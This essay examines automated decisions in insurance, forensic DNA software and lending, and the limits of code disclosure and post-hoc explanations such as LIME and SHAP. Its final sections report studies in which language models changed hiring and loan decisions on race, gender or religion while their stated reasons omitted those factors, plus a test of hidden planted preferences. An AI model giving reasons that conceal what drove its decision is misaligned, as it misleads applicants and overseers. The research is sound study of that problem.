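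Like Medicare's rule against ending care on a prediction alone, a law requiring a physician to make the decision may encourage concealment, because it gives insurers a reason to record automated denials as a doctor's work. Medicare and Medicaid avoid this problem for simple coding errors by using software that automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

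### When a reviewer does not need the system's reasons

Defenders of human review can reply that a competent doctor with the full file doesn't need to know how a recommendation was produced. She can apply the policy to the patient and reach her own conclusion, just as a judge can try a case fairly without knowing what first made the police suspicious. Van Terheyden's outside reviewer reached a sound decision from his medical record, and that decision, as reported, did not depend on how PxDx worked. Learning how the software produced its recommendation might even make a reviewer less independent.

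This seems right for an individual decision if the reviewer has enough time to read the evidence. The time needed depends on the case. A duplicate bill may take seconds, while a disputed rehabilitation stay could take half an hour. An insurer can check whether its doctors had enough time by comparing the number of cases with the hours they worked, as the figures for PxDx illustrate.

The reviewer also needs authority to disagree without penalty. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises concerns that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to question a recommendation. A scorecard that rewards speed is stronger evidence of this than a low rate of disagreement, because the software might usually be right.

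A reviewer needs evidence that comes from somewhere other than the system she is checking. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-written summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. If the summary of a rehabilitation patient's file omits an infection that made the patient miss a week of therapy, a careful doctor may spend half an hour on the case and still reach the wrong conclusion. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this may save less time.

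An insurer could test whether its reviewers are independent before relying on them. Suppose it gives its doctors 400 past files and attaches a denial recommendation to a random half. If they deny 20 per cent of the files without a recommendation and 45 per cent of those with one, the recommendation produced about 25 extra denials per 100 files that carried it, all signed by a doctor.

Even an independent reviewer sees only the files that reach her. If software helps set the review dates, as nH Predict does at UnitedHealth, it affects how long cover lasts even if she judges every file well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test of responsibility called tracing, which a system passes only if its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. That person need not be the doctor who signs, but someone at the insurer has to know how the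 software chooses cases and be able to change it.

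## Disclosure too long, too technical or too vague to use

An insurer whose doctors sign refusals without reading them might respond to criticism by disclosing more about its software. The disclosure would not help the patient in the rehabilitation claim if it consisted of thousands of pages of program code, a formula she could not apply to her own file, or a sentence about her "clinical profile" that was too vague to dispute.

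Courts and regulators have encountered all of these problems in a murder case, a dispute over a phone contract, and the letters that American lenders send to people they turn down.

### 170,000 lines and a pen

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. The DNA samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver and the mask.

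New Jersey's criminal courts admit a new scientific method only if scientists in the relevant fields generally accept it. At the hearing on whether TrueAllele met this standard, Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that makes it, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code and the records of its development. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled on that request in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

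Perlin said TrueAllele's code was a trade secret and that the defence did not need it. He also said reading it would take far too long. The code has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical text, and at ten lines an hour a reader would need 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work.

Cybergenetics nevertheless offered to let a defence expert carry out an inspection. He would have had to use a computer supplied by the company, without a phone or storage device, under video surveillance and with a company representative watching. He could take notes only by hand, and any breach of the terms would automatically have cost him $1 million. The State later moved the inspection to the prosecutor's office and dropped some conditions, including one that made the expert surrender his notes. It kept the handwriting rule and the automatic penalty, and it wanted the defence to carry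 $3 million of liability insurance.

Perlin's figure assumes that a person reads every line. Nathaniel Adams, who had found the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software, wanted to compile and run the code instead, which he said a rigorous inspection required. Running it would let him trace a single sample through the program. He also said he would need to consult specialists in fields such as biology and statistics. Search tools, and now language models, can also get through 170,000 lines far faster than a person can, but experts can't use them on a machine where they may only look at the screen.

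The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, noting that the State would let the expert view the code and take notes. The appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021. They reasoned that if visual inspection would take more than eight years, as Perlin had estimated, the State's offer did not give adequate access.

The appeal judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code under a protective order. The trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. The appeal judges left the exact terms of the order to him, but noted that the model order of a federal court in California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases in the world, lets experts print portions of code and sets no automatic fine.

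The defence also won access to design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. These add to the material but make the code easier to use. Adams could spend weeks looking for a function like the one that dropped loci at 97 per cent, but a single entry in a change log might show him where it is.

### Whether testing can replace reading

The State argued that testing, not reading the code, shows whether a program like TrueAllele is reliable. It cited 36 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals, and professional guidelines that call for testing but do not require code review. Eighteen courts had already refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code.

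Tests can establish a good deal. TrueAllele, like the New York program, reports a likelihood ratio, with Hp and Hd again standing for the prosecution's and the defence's hypotheses. If the ratios are correct, then for any number k:

Pr(LR ≥ k | Hd) ≤ 1/k

This holds because every result with a ratio of at least k is at least k times less probable under Hd than under Hp. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 under Hp, so they add up to at most 1/k under Hd. Testers can check this without seeing any code. If they compare mixtures with 10,000 people known not to have contributed, ratios of 1,000 or more should come up about ten times at most. If they come up 200 times, the program overstates the evidence.

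The appeal judges objected that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, whereas a laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample. They were right about the ratio in a single defendant's case, but a large batch of tests can still show whether the ratios are generally too high. This method is impractical for the highest ratios, because checking a ratio of a billion would take billions of comparisons.

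The objections to the actual studies are stronger. Perlin was an author of six of the seven published studies and advised on the seventh. Upturn told the court that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the State cited. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists, added that the program's behaviour can change abruptly from one sample to another, so correct results on the samples tested do not guarantee correct results on others. New York's laboratory also had validation studies, and they did not reveal the removal function.

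The rival program STRmix is a weaker example for the defence than the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, first suggested. Early in the opinion, the judges wrote that analysts discovered STRmix's coding errors after a court forced its developer to reveal the code. Later they accepted that testing had caught errors in the program first. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors also asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the opinion relied on incorrect information.

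Pickett had reason to ask for the code as well as test results, because tests could estimate how often TrueAllele goes wrong, but only the code could show whether an undisclosed rule had affected the analysis of the ski mask sample.

### A formula for a woman refused a phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the courts call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

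An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna had to determine what the company must disclose, and it appointed an expert. He said the company had to give her the personal data it held on her that went into the score, the mathematical formula behind it, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He added a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

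The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because a person in CK's position could not readily understand either.

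The judges held that complexity did not excuse the company from explaining. CK must be able to understand which of her data it used. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the Vienna court finds that the score the company showed her differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must also explain why.

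Suppose the formula gives her 0.31 for her address because she registered it between one and two years ago. The number is accurate, but she can do nothing with it. If the company instead writes that she would have passed with three years at the same address, she can check the date on her registration. She might find that the company had recorded a move within the same building as a new address.

### Who gets to check the plain version

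The expert in Vienna could reply that nobody can write such a sentence without the formula. Somebody has to enter three years into the formula and check whether the score crosses the threshold. If CK receives only the simplified account, she must trust that Dun & Bradstreet did this honestly, and it had already sent her information that seemed to contradict its own assessment. The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could supply false ones.

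The objection is right about checking. Someone has to compare the explanation with the formula, and that person needs the technical material the expert listed, even though CK can understand the explanation without the formula. The judgment partly provides for this. If a company believes that information it owes the customer contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judgment also rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because that law fixed the result in advance.

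This procedure leaves a gap, because a company could argue that it need not hand its formula to the court. The duty to hand material over applies to information that the company would otherwise have to give the customer, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had just said that the Regulation does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm. Supervisory authorities have a separate power to demand any information they need for their work, so CK's best chance of having the explanation checked may be to persuade the authority to use that power.

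### Clear models and missed mistakes

An experiment gives some reason to doubt that CK should get the formula along with the plain account and ignore whatever she doesn't need. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price from the apartment's features, while others saw only the features and the result.

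People who saw the workings of a simple model, one that only added up weighted features, were better at predicting its output if it had few features. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought information overload was the likely cause.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about appeals. Its participants judged strangers' apartments, whereas the rehabilitation patient knows that her husband is dead and needs no statistical skill to see that the file is wrong. But the experiment does count against the assumption that extra material is harmless. A page of weights draws the reader's attention to the arithmetic, which may be correct, and away from the entry that makes the answer absurd.

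### Four reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach its qualifying score.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, an official compliance comment from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, a lender's reasons for rejecting an applicant must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. If software rejects her, the reasons must come from the factors the software used. If she passes that stage and a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons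 must come from what the officer reviewed.

The health insurer's letter would fail this test because it gives the policy's standard, "not medically necessary", without naming a factor behind the decision. A lender's "insufficient creditworthiness" has the same flaw. A comparable rule for insurance would have required the insurer to write "predicted length of stay" and perhaps "living situation". The second phrase might have been enough to make the patient ask what her file contained about her household.

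But the rule requires little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The concern about overload is sensible, but the limit also leaves the lender to decide which factors to name. The CFPB suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

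These methods can give different answers. Suppose a bank's scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 40, and an applicant scores 29:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of employment | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Credit history | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the bank names two reasons, comparing her with people who barely passed gives length of employment and recent inquiries, while comparing her with all applicants gives income and length of employment. Both notices would be accurate and lawful, but they could lead her to fix different things. Neither would state that she was 11 points short, or that matching the average successful borrower on length of employment would have gained her only five points.

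Many lenders work from a checklist. The longest sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 reasons to tick, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", followed by a space for others. If the real reason is not listed, ticking the closest one does not satisfy the rule. A lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick a box about credit references in general. If it ticked the general box, an applicant with excellent references from a finance company would send in more of them and fail again.

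### The withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB later applied these rules to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. It took the position that lenders could not escape the duty by using a model they did not understand well enough to explain.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed checklists and vague wording in the reasons lenders give for credit decisions. The agency warned that if a model rejected someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that profession predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. He might need to know the type of shop, its location or what he bought. The agency cited a 2008 complaint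 in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a lender had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in consumer litigation.

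The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July. None of the three main changes listed in the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), concerns the reasons for a refusal. The official comments and the warning about ticking the closest box remain in place.

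Borrowers can no longer rely on the agency's examples, which mattered most where the older text is vague. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason can now point out that the comments accept a phrase as short as "length of residence". A borrower can answer that the rule requires specific reasons, but she no longer has a current statement from the regulator that "purchasing history" is probably not specific enough.

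Even a precise notice may now be less useful to someone denied a loan. One of the 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the "effects test", which let borrowers challenge a policy because it fell more heavily on a protected group, without proving that the lender intended this. A woman who learns that she was denied a loan because of her profession, and that most people in that profession are women, now has one fewer way to argue that the lender may not use that criterion.

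### How hard it is to find a short reason

The CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own score, as it does in a scorecard. For a scorecard, a computer can improve on comparing averages by finding the smallest set of facts in the application that guarantees refusal, whatever the rest contains.

Suppose a lender awards points for five yes-or-no facts: 12 for no missed payments, 8 for a steady job, 6 for owning a home, 5 for an old bank account and 4 for no recent inquiries. The maximum is 35 and the pass mark is 18, so an applicant fails if she loses at least 18 points. One applicant loses 12 points for missed payments, 8 for having no steady job and 4 for recent inquiries. Adding her losses from the largest down gives 20 after the first two, which is enough to fail her. Missed payments and the lack of a steady job therefore guarantee the refusal by themselves, and the inquiries made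 no difference. Neither fact would have been enough alone, nor would any other, so these two are the shortest complete reason.

Sorting and adding takes a computer almost no time, even with thousands of inputs. This method fails for a neural network because the effect of one fact depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of losses to sort. Suppose the network has 50 yes-or-no inputs and someone proposes ten facts as a sufficient reason. To confirm this by brute force, a computer would have to try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations of the other 40 inputs. There are also about 10 billion sets of ten facts to consider.

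*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that there is always a quick method for finding a smallest sufficient reason in linear models, which add up weighted inputs. It also proved that, for neural networks, the same task belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

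The proof concerns the worst case, so a real lender may still find the search manageable for a particular network and applicant. It also concerns only the shortest reason with a complete guarantee. A lender could instead give a slightly longer reason, or one that holds for 99 per cent of realistic applications, although an approximate reason may leave out a factor that mattered. The complete guarantee also covers combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and accounting for them can make the reason longer than any applicant needs.

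The result also does not make every linear model easy to explain. If a model has 2,000 inputs of roughly equal weight, a computer could find the shortest reason quickly, but that reason might contain hundreds of facts, too many for a reader to use. A lender also cannot use the proof to excuse a vague notice, because Regulation B requires the principal reasons, not the smallest set.

### Adequate for whom, and for what

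A disclosure is adequate only for a particular reader with a particular task. TrueAllele's code is good evidence for Adams if he can run it and has the change log, but poor evidence if he can only read it and take notes by hand. CK could use a sentence about her address to find a mistake in her file, but the Vienna court could not use it to check whether the company was telling the truth. An organisation's claim to be transparent can be verified only if the organisation names who is supposed to use the material and what that person should be able to do with it before the deadline.

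Identifying what each reader needs to do with a disclosure also settles disputes about its length. When critics demand the formula and then call it unreadable, they usually want the formula for an auditor and a readable explanation for the applicant. Companies can fairly complain if both demands are made on behalf of the same reader.

Organisations can test a disclosure before they rely on it. Suppose a lender recruits 200 people and gives each an invented identity and a refused application. Every file contains one wrong entry that caused the refusal, and participants have half an hour to find it. Half the group receive a notice naming two factors, and the other half receive the same notice with the full formula attached. If 62 people in the first group find the error and only 41 in the second do, the lender should leave the formula out of its letters.

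## Explanations that name the wrong criteria

A short notice helps an applicant only if it names the factors that decided her case. When a learned model makes the decision, the lender often gets the factors for the notice from a second program, which explains the model's output afterwards. This post-hoc explanation can be brief and specific but still wrong. Language models raise the same problem because they can write fluent reasons for almost any decision.

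### How the common methods work

Research on credit scoring mostly studies two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's file and runs the lender's model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies that resemble the original. The inputs with the largest weights become the reasons. They describe how the model behaves near this applicant and may not hold for anyone else.

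SHAP divides credit among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The payoff here is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. The program reveals her inputs one at a time, notes how far the expected score moves at each step, and averages the results over every possible order. The credit for input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

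where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the expected score once the program knows the inputs in S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the file that would have altered the outcome, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". The query that raised the rehabilitation patient's prediction from 14 days to 23 worked similarly.

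### A refusal that depends on postcode alone

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from a list of postcodes and approves everyone else. It ignores missed payments, but most people in the listed postcodes have some. The bank's checklist of reasons does not include postcode, so its explanation program looks for the factor on the checklist that best reproduces the model's decisions, and settles on missed payments. For 100 applicants, the results are:

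| Listed postcode | Missed payments | Applicants | Model's decision | Decision the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 38 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | 57 | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | 3 | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | 2 | Approve | Refuse |

Missed payments played no part in any of the 41 refusals, even though the explanation matches 38 of them and 95 of the 100 decisions overall. Developers call this kind of match fidelity, and 95 per cent would look excellent in a validation report.

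Only the other five applicants' files show the mistake. A reviewer who draws ten files at random has a 58 per cent chance of seeing none of those five. Two of the applicants got their loans despite missed payments, so they have no reason to complain. The other three might complain, but each knows of only one refusal, which the bank could dismiss as an oddity. One of the 38 might pay every bill on time until her record is clean, apply again and be refused again.

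A reviewer who can query the model does not need to find the five. She deletes the missed payments from one of the 38 files and gets another refusal. Then she restores them, changes the postcode and gets an approval.

Adding postcode to the explanation program's inputs would help, but SHAP could still give a misleading answer, depending on how it calculates the expected score. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) describes two common definitions of it. The interventional definition fills in the unknown inputs from the whole population, while the observational one fills them in from people who share the known inputs.

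For one of the 38 applicants, SHAP divides 59 points between postcode and missed payments, because the average refusal rate is 41 per cent and hers is 100. Under the interventional definition, postcode gets all 59, because adding her missed payments does not change the expected refusal rate. Under the observational definition, the split depends on which feature SHAP adds first. The bank refused 38 of the 40 applicants with missed payments, so adding missed payments first raises the expected refusal rate from 41 to 95 per cent. Missed payments then get 54 points and postcode gets 5. If SHAP adds postcode first, postcode gets all 59. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives postcode 32 points and missed payments 27.

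Both calculations are correct. The observational version measures how much each fact helps predict the decision, and missed payments help a good deal. But a bank would be wrong to tell her that missed payments accounted for nearly half of her refusal.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

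The researchers then compared six methods. One of their tests used a neural network with seven inputs, trained to reproduce the risk ratings that a program called COMPAS had given criminal defendants. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. However, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to people who worked or did research in the field. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

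Because explanation methods can disagree, the reason an applicant receives may depend on which one the lender uses, and the lender is unlikely to name the method in her letter. The methods measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong.

Newer work on lending has found instability within a single method. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP's rankings across different models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The rankings of the strongest and weakest variables were stable, but those in the middle varied considerably. If an American lender gives four reasons for a refusal, the first could therefore hold across models while the fourth would change with a different model. That fourth reason might still be true of the model in use, because different models can use the same data differently. Two runs of LIME on the same file can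 also give different explanations, which is less excusable. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) attributes this to LIME's random alterations.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. An auditor who takes agreement between LIME and SHAP as confirmation that an explanation is correct would need to know whether the developers had trained the model to produce that agreement.

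### Explanations in a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these methods cannot settle a dispute when the party explaining a decision has an interest in the outcome. A bank knows that a rejected applicant may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has little reason to choose one that helps her. The argument does not apply to cooperative settings, such as a company building a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, because both sides want the tool to work.

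They also hold that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Each explanation method has to assume what it means for an input to contribute, and several assumptions are reasonable. In medicine, the actual cause of a disease may be missing from the data. If the disease comes from smoking and the model has no input for smoking, an explanation might name age instead.

The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and, for SHAP, the group of people with whom the program compares the applicant. To show how much freedom this gives, Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes records. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who received the same prediction. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 valid counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of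 those valid for one model were also valid for another.

An outside examiner cannot tell whether an explanation has anything to do with the model unless she can query the model. Bordt and colleagues say that once she can, she should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly.

They contrast this with how people come to trust a human expert. Someone who doubts an expert's decision can ask for reasons, test them and come back with more questions. An expert who gives false reasons risks losing that trust. A bank that sends a single letter to an applicant it will never deal with again has no such incentive to be truthful.

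The claim that there is no true reason does not hold for every model. The postcode model has one, and any notice that names missed payments is wrong about it. Even for a complicated model, particular statements can be true or false. One query can settle whether an applicant would have been approved without the missed payments. A query is much less useful for finding out whether the bank chose not to give another true statement that would have embarrassed it.

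Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an invented case in which a lender refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and when she reapplies two years later after a raise, she gets the loan. But she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest factors, so it should have reported gender, but it withheld that explanation because it revealed discrimination.

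Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor can rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure. Honest choices about how to search for counterfactuals and how to measure a "small" change produce so much variety that the selected ones do not stand out. In another of their examples, the rejected applicant is a woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. A lender could defend either of two ways to measure the smallest change. If the lender counts how many factors change, the best counterfactual makes her a man earning €28,000. If the lender measures overall distance, the best counterfactual leaves her a woman and gives her a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age.

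Operators can also deliberately mislead the explanation tools themselves, including LIME and SHAP.

### Replies to the argument

Some defences of post-hoc explanation concern settings that the argument already exempts. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends it as an aid to scientific discovery, where researchers have every reason to want the right answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) is closer to the cases in dispute, because a hospital and an insurer might use the same model. But a doctor seeking a diagnosis shares her patient's aim, while an insurer explaining why it stopped paying may not, so a defence that holds for diagnosis does not automatically hold for an insurance appeal.

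*ExpProof* (2025) responds to this argument by proposing that organisations accompany their explanations with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A bank could use one to show that it had computed an explanation properly from a confidential model, which would make it much harder for the bank to invent reasons. But in the postcode example, the bank would not need to invent anything. It could prove that it had carried out the observational SHAP calculation and still tell the applicant that missed payments counted against her.

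Explanations can be useful even to an examiner who can query the model. *XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that they substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, which could matter a great deal to a regulator with a small budget. However, the paper left approximate and incorrect explanations, the ones a regulator should worry about, to future research.

Applicants could instead pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. If the bank told the 38 that missed payments caused their refusals, its loans to the two people who had also missed payments would contradict that explanation, provided those two joined the pool. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proved that such checks may take an impractically large number of queries for models with many inputs. An explanation that applies only to people almost identical to one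 applicant is hard to contradict, because almost nobody else fits it.

Günther and colleagues, who include two of the four people who made the 2022 argument, have since extended it to honest organisations. An outsider who knows only the decision can list all the models that would have produced it, and an explanation rules out some of them. The researchers count the explanation as informative only if the remaining models are, as a group, less complex than before, measured by how well a group of models can fit random noise. They prove that common explanations, including SHAP and counterfactuals, are uninformative by this measure when the model could be arbitrarily complex.

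An individual counterfactual can still be true despite the proof. Alice learned something true about her own application that helped her get a loan, but she learned almost nothing about how the lender treated anyone else. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations informative by also vouching that the model is simple or that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant. "Missed payments led to your refusal" would then come with a statement such as "and this holds for everyone whose income and age are close to yours", which the three refused applicants with clean records could disprove.

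### Reasons written by language models

An organisation might use a language model to turn the output of an explanation program into a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested how accurately models describe another system's adverse decisions. Every model correctly reproduced at least 90 per cent of the applicants' data. But two smaller models got the direction of a factor's influence right only 71 to 76 per cent of the time, so an applicant could read that a factor had counted against her when it had helped. The most expensive models did much better. Some errors occurred because a model's prior expectations overrode the material it had been given. Others occurred when nothing in that material seemed to support the refusal and the model made up a reason.

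When a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no separate record to compare with its stated reasons. Researchers therefore change one fact in the case, run it again and, if the decision changes, check whether the stated reasons mention that fact.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave the models real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. The warnings worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. The differences favoured Black and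 female candidates, and persisted when the researchers removed language about diversity from the employer's description.

The researchers searched for keywords in the reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave, and also had GPT-4o review those reasons. They found no mention of race or gender in the conditions where the decisions showed a statistically significant difference. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason step by step, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of these résumés.

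This design finds only the factors that researchers think to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of applications and suggest factors, then created versions of each application with and without each factor. They tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. If a factor has no effect, decisions should change about equally often in each direction, so a clear imbalance suggests that the factor affects them. The researchers reported a factor as unmentioned if the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

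| Task and model | Factor | Effect on approval rate (percentage points) | Changed decisions whose reasons cited it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, Claude Sonnet 4 | Name suggesting a Black or female candidate | +10 to 11 | 0 of 63 résumés | Karvonen and Marks |
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish language ability | +4.0 | 30% or less | Arcuschin and colleagues |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Proficiency in English | +4.8 | 30% or less | Arcuschin and colleagues |
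| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority rather than minority religion | −3.7 | 12.4% | Arcuschin and colleagues |
| Admissions, Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 | 30% or less | Arcuschin and colleagues |

The religion result came from 2,500 loan applications, so the model approved about 90 more of them when the applicant had a minority religion than when the applicant had a majority one. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, the model's reasoning treated his debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

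The 12.4 per cent figure is less precise than it looks because the model answered each version only once, and small changes of wording can alter a language model's answer regardless of their meaning. Some of the changed decisions may have had nothing to do with religion, and an explanation that left religion out would then have been accurate. The imbalance across thousands of applications is much better evidence than any single pair.

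The results have other limitations. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and rewriting a file to change one factor may also change something else. About a third of the reported effects had confidence intervals that included zero. All seven models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The researchers did test their method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, and the method caught 85 per cent of these planted preferences.

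Models also differ in how much they disclose. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 per cent. But mentioning a factor does not remove its influence, and Grok sometimes called an applicant's background irrelevant to a loan. If the background still changed the decision, the applicant would be worse off than if the response had not mentioned it. Training in step-by-step reasoning did not obviously improve disclosure, since QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned factors on loans as a related model without that training.

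Earlier research found much the same outside these tasks. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which models answered questions according to stereotypes and then justified the answers without mentioning the stereotyped characteristic.

In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence that a model's explanation of one decision helps people or programs predict what the model will do in altered cases. It also describes a failure by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when the researchers kept the occupation but changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced. Because they changed race and marital status together, the example does not show which one mattered.

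These findings are compatible because an explanation can be very useful for predicting a model's decisions without helping someone find out why it refused her. In the postcode example, anyone who believed that missed payments caused refusals would predict 95 of 100 decisions correctly.

### Incomplete, false or meant to mislead

It takes different evidence to show that an explanation is incomplete, that it is false, and that someone meant it to mislead, but critics often call all of these explanations dishonest.

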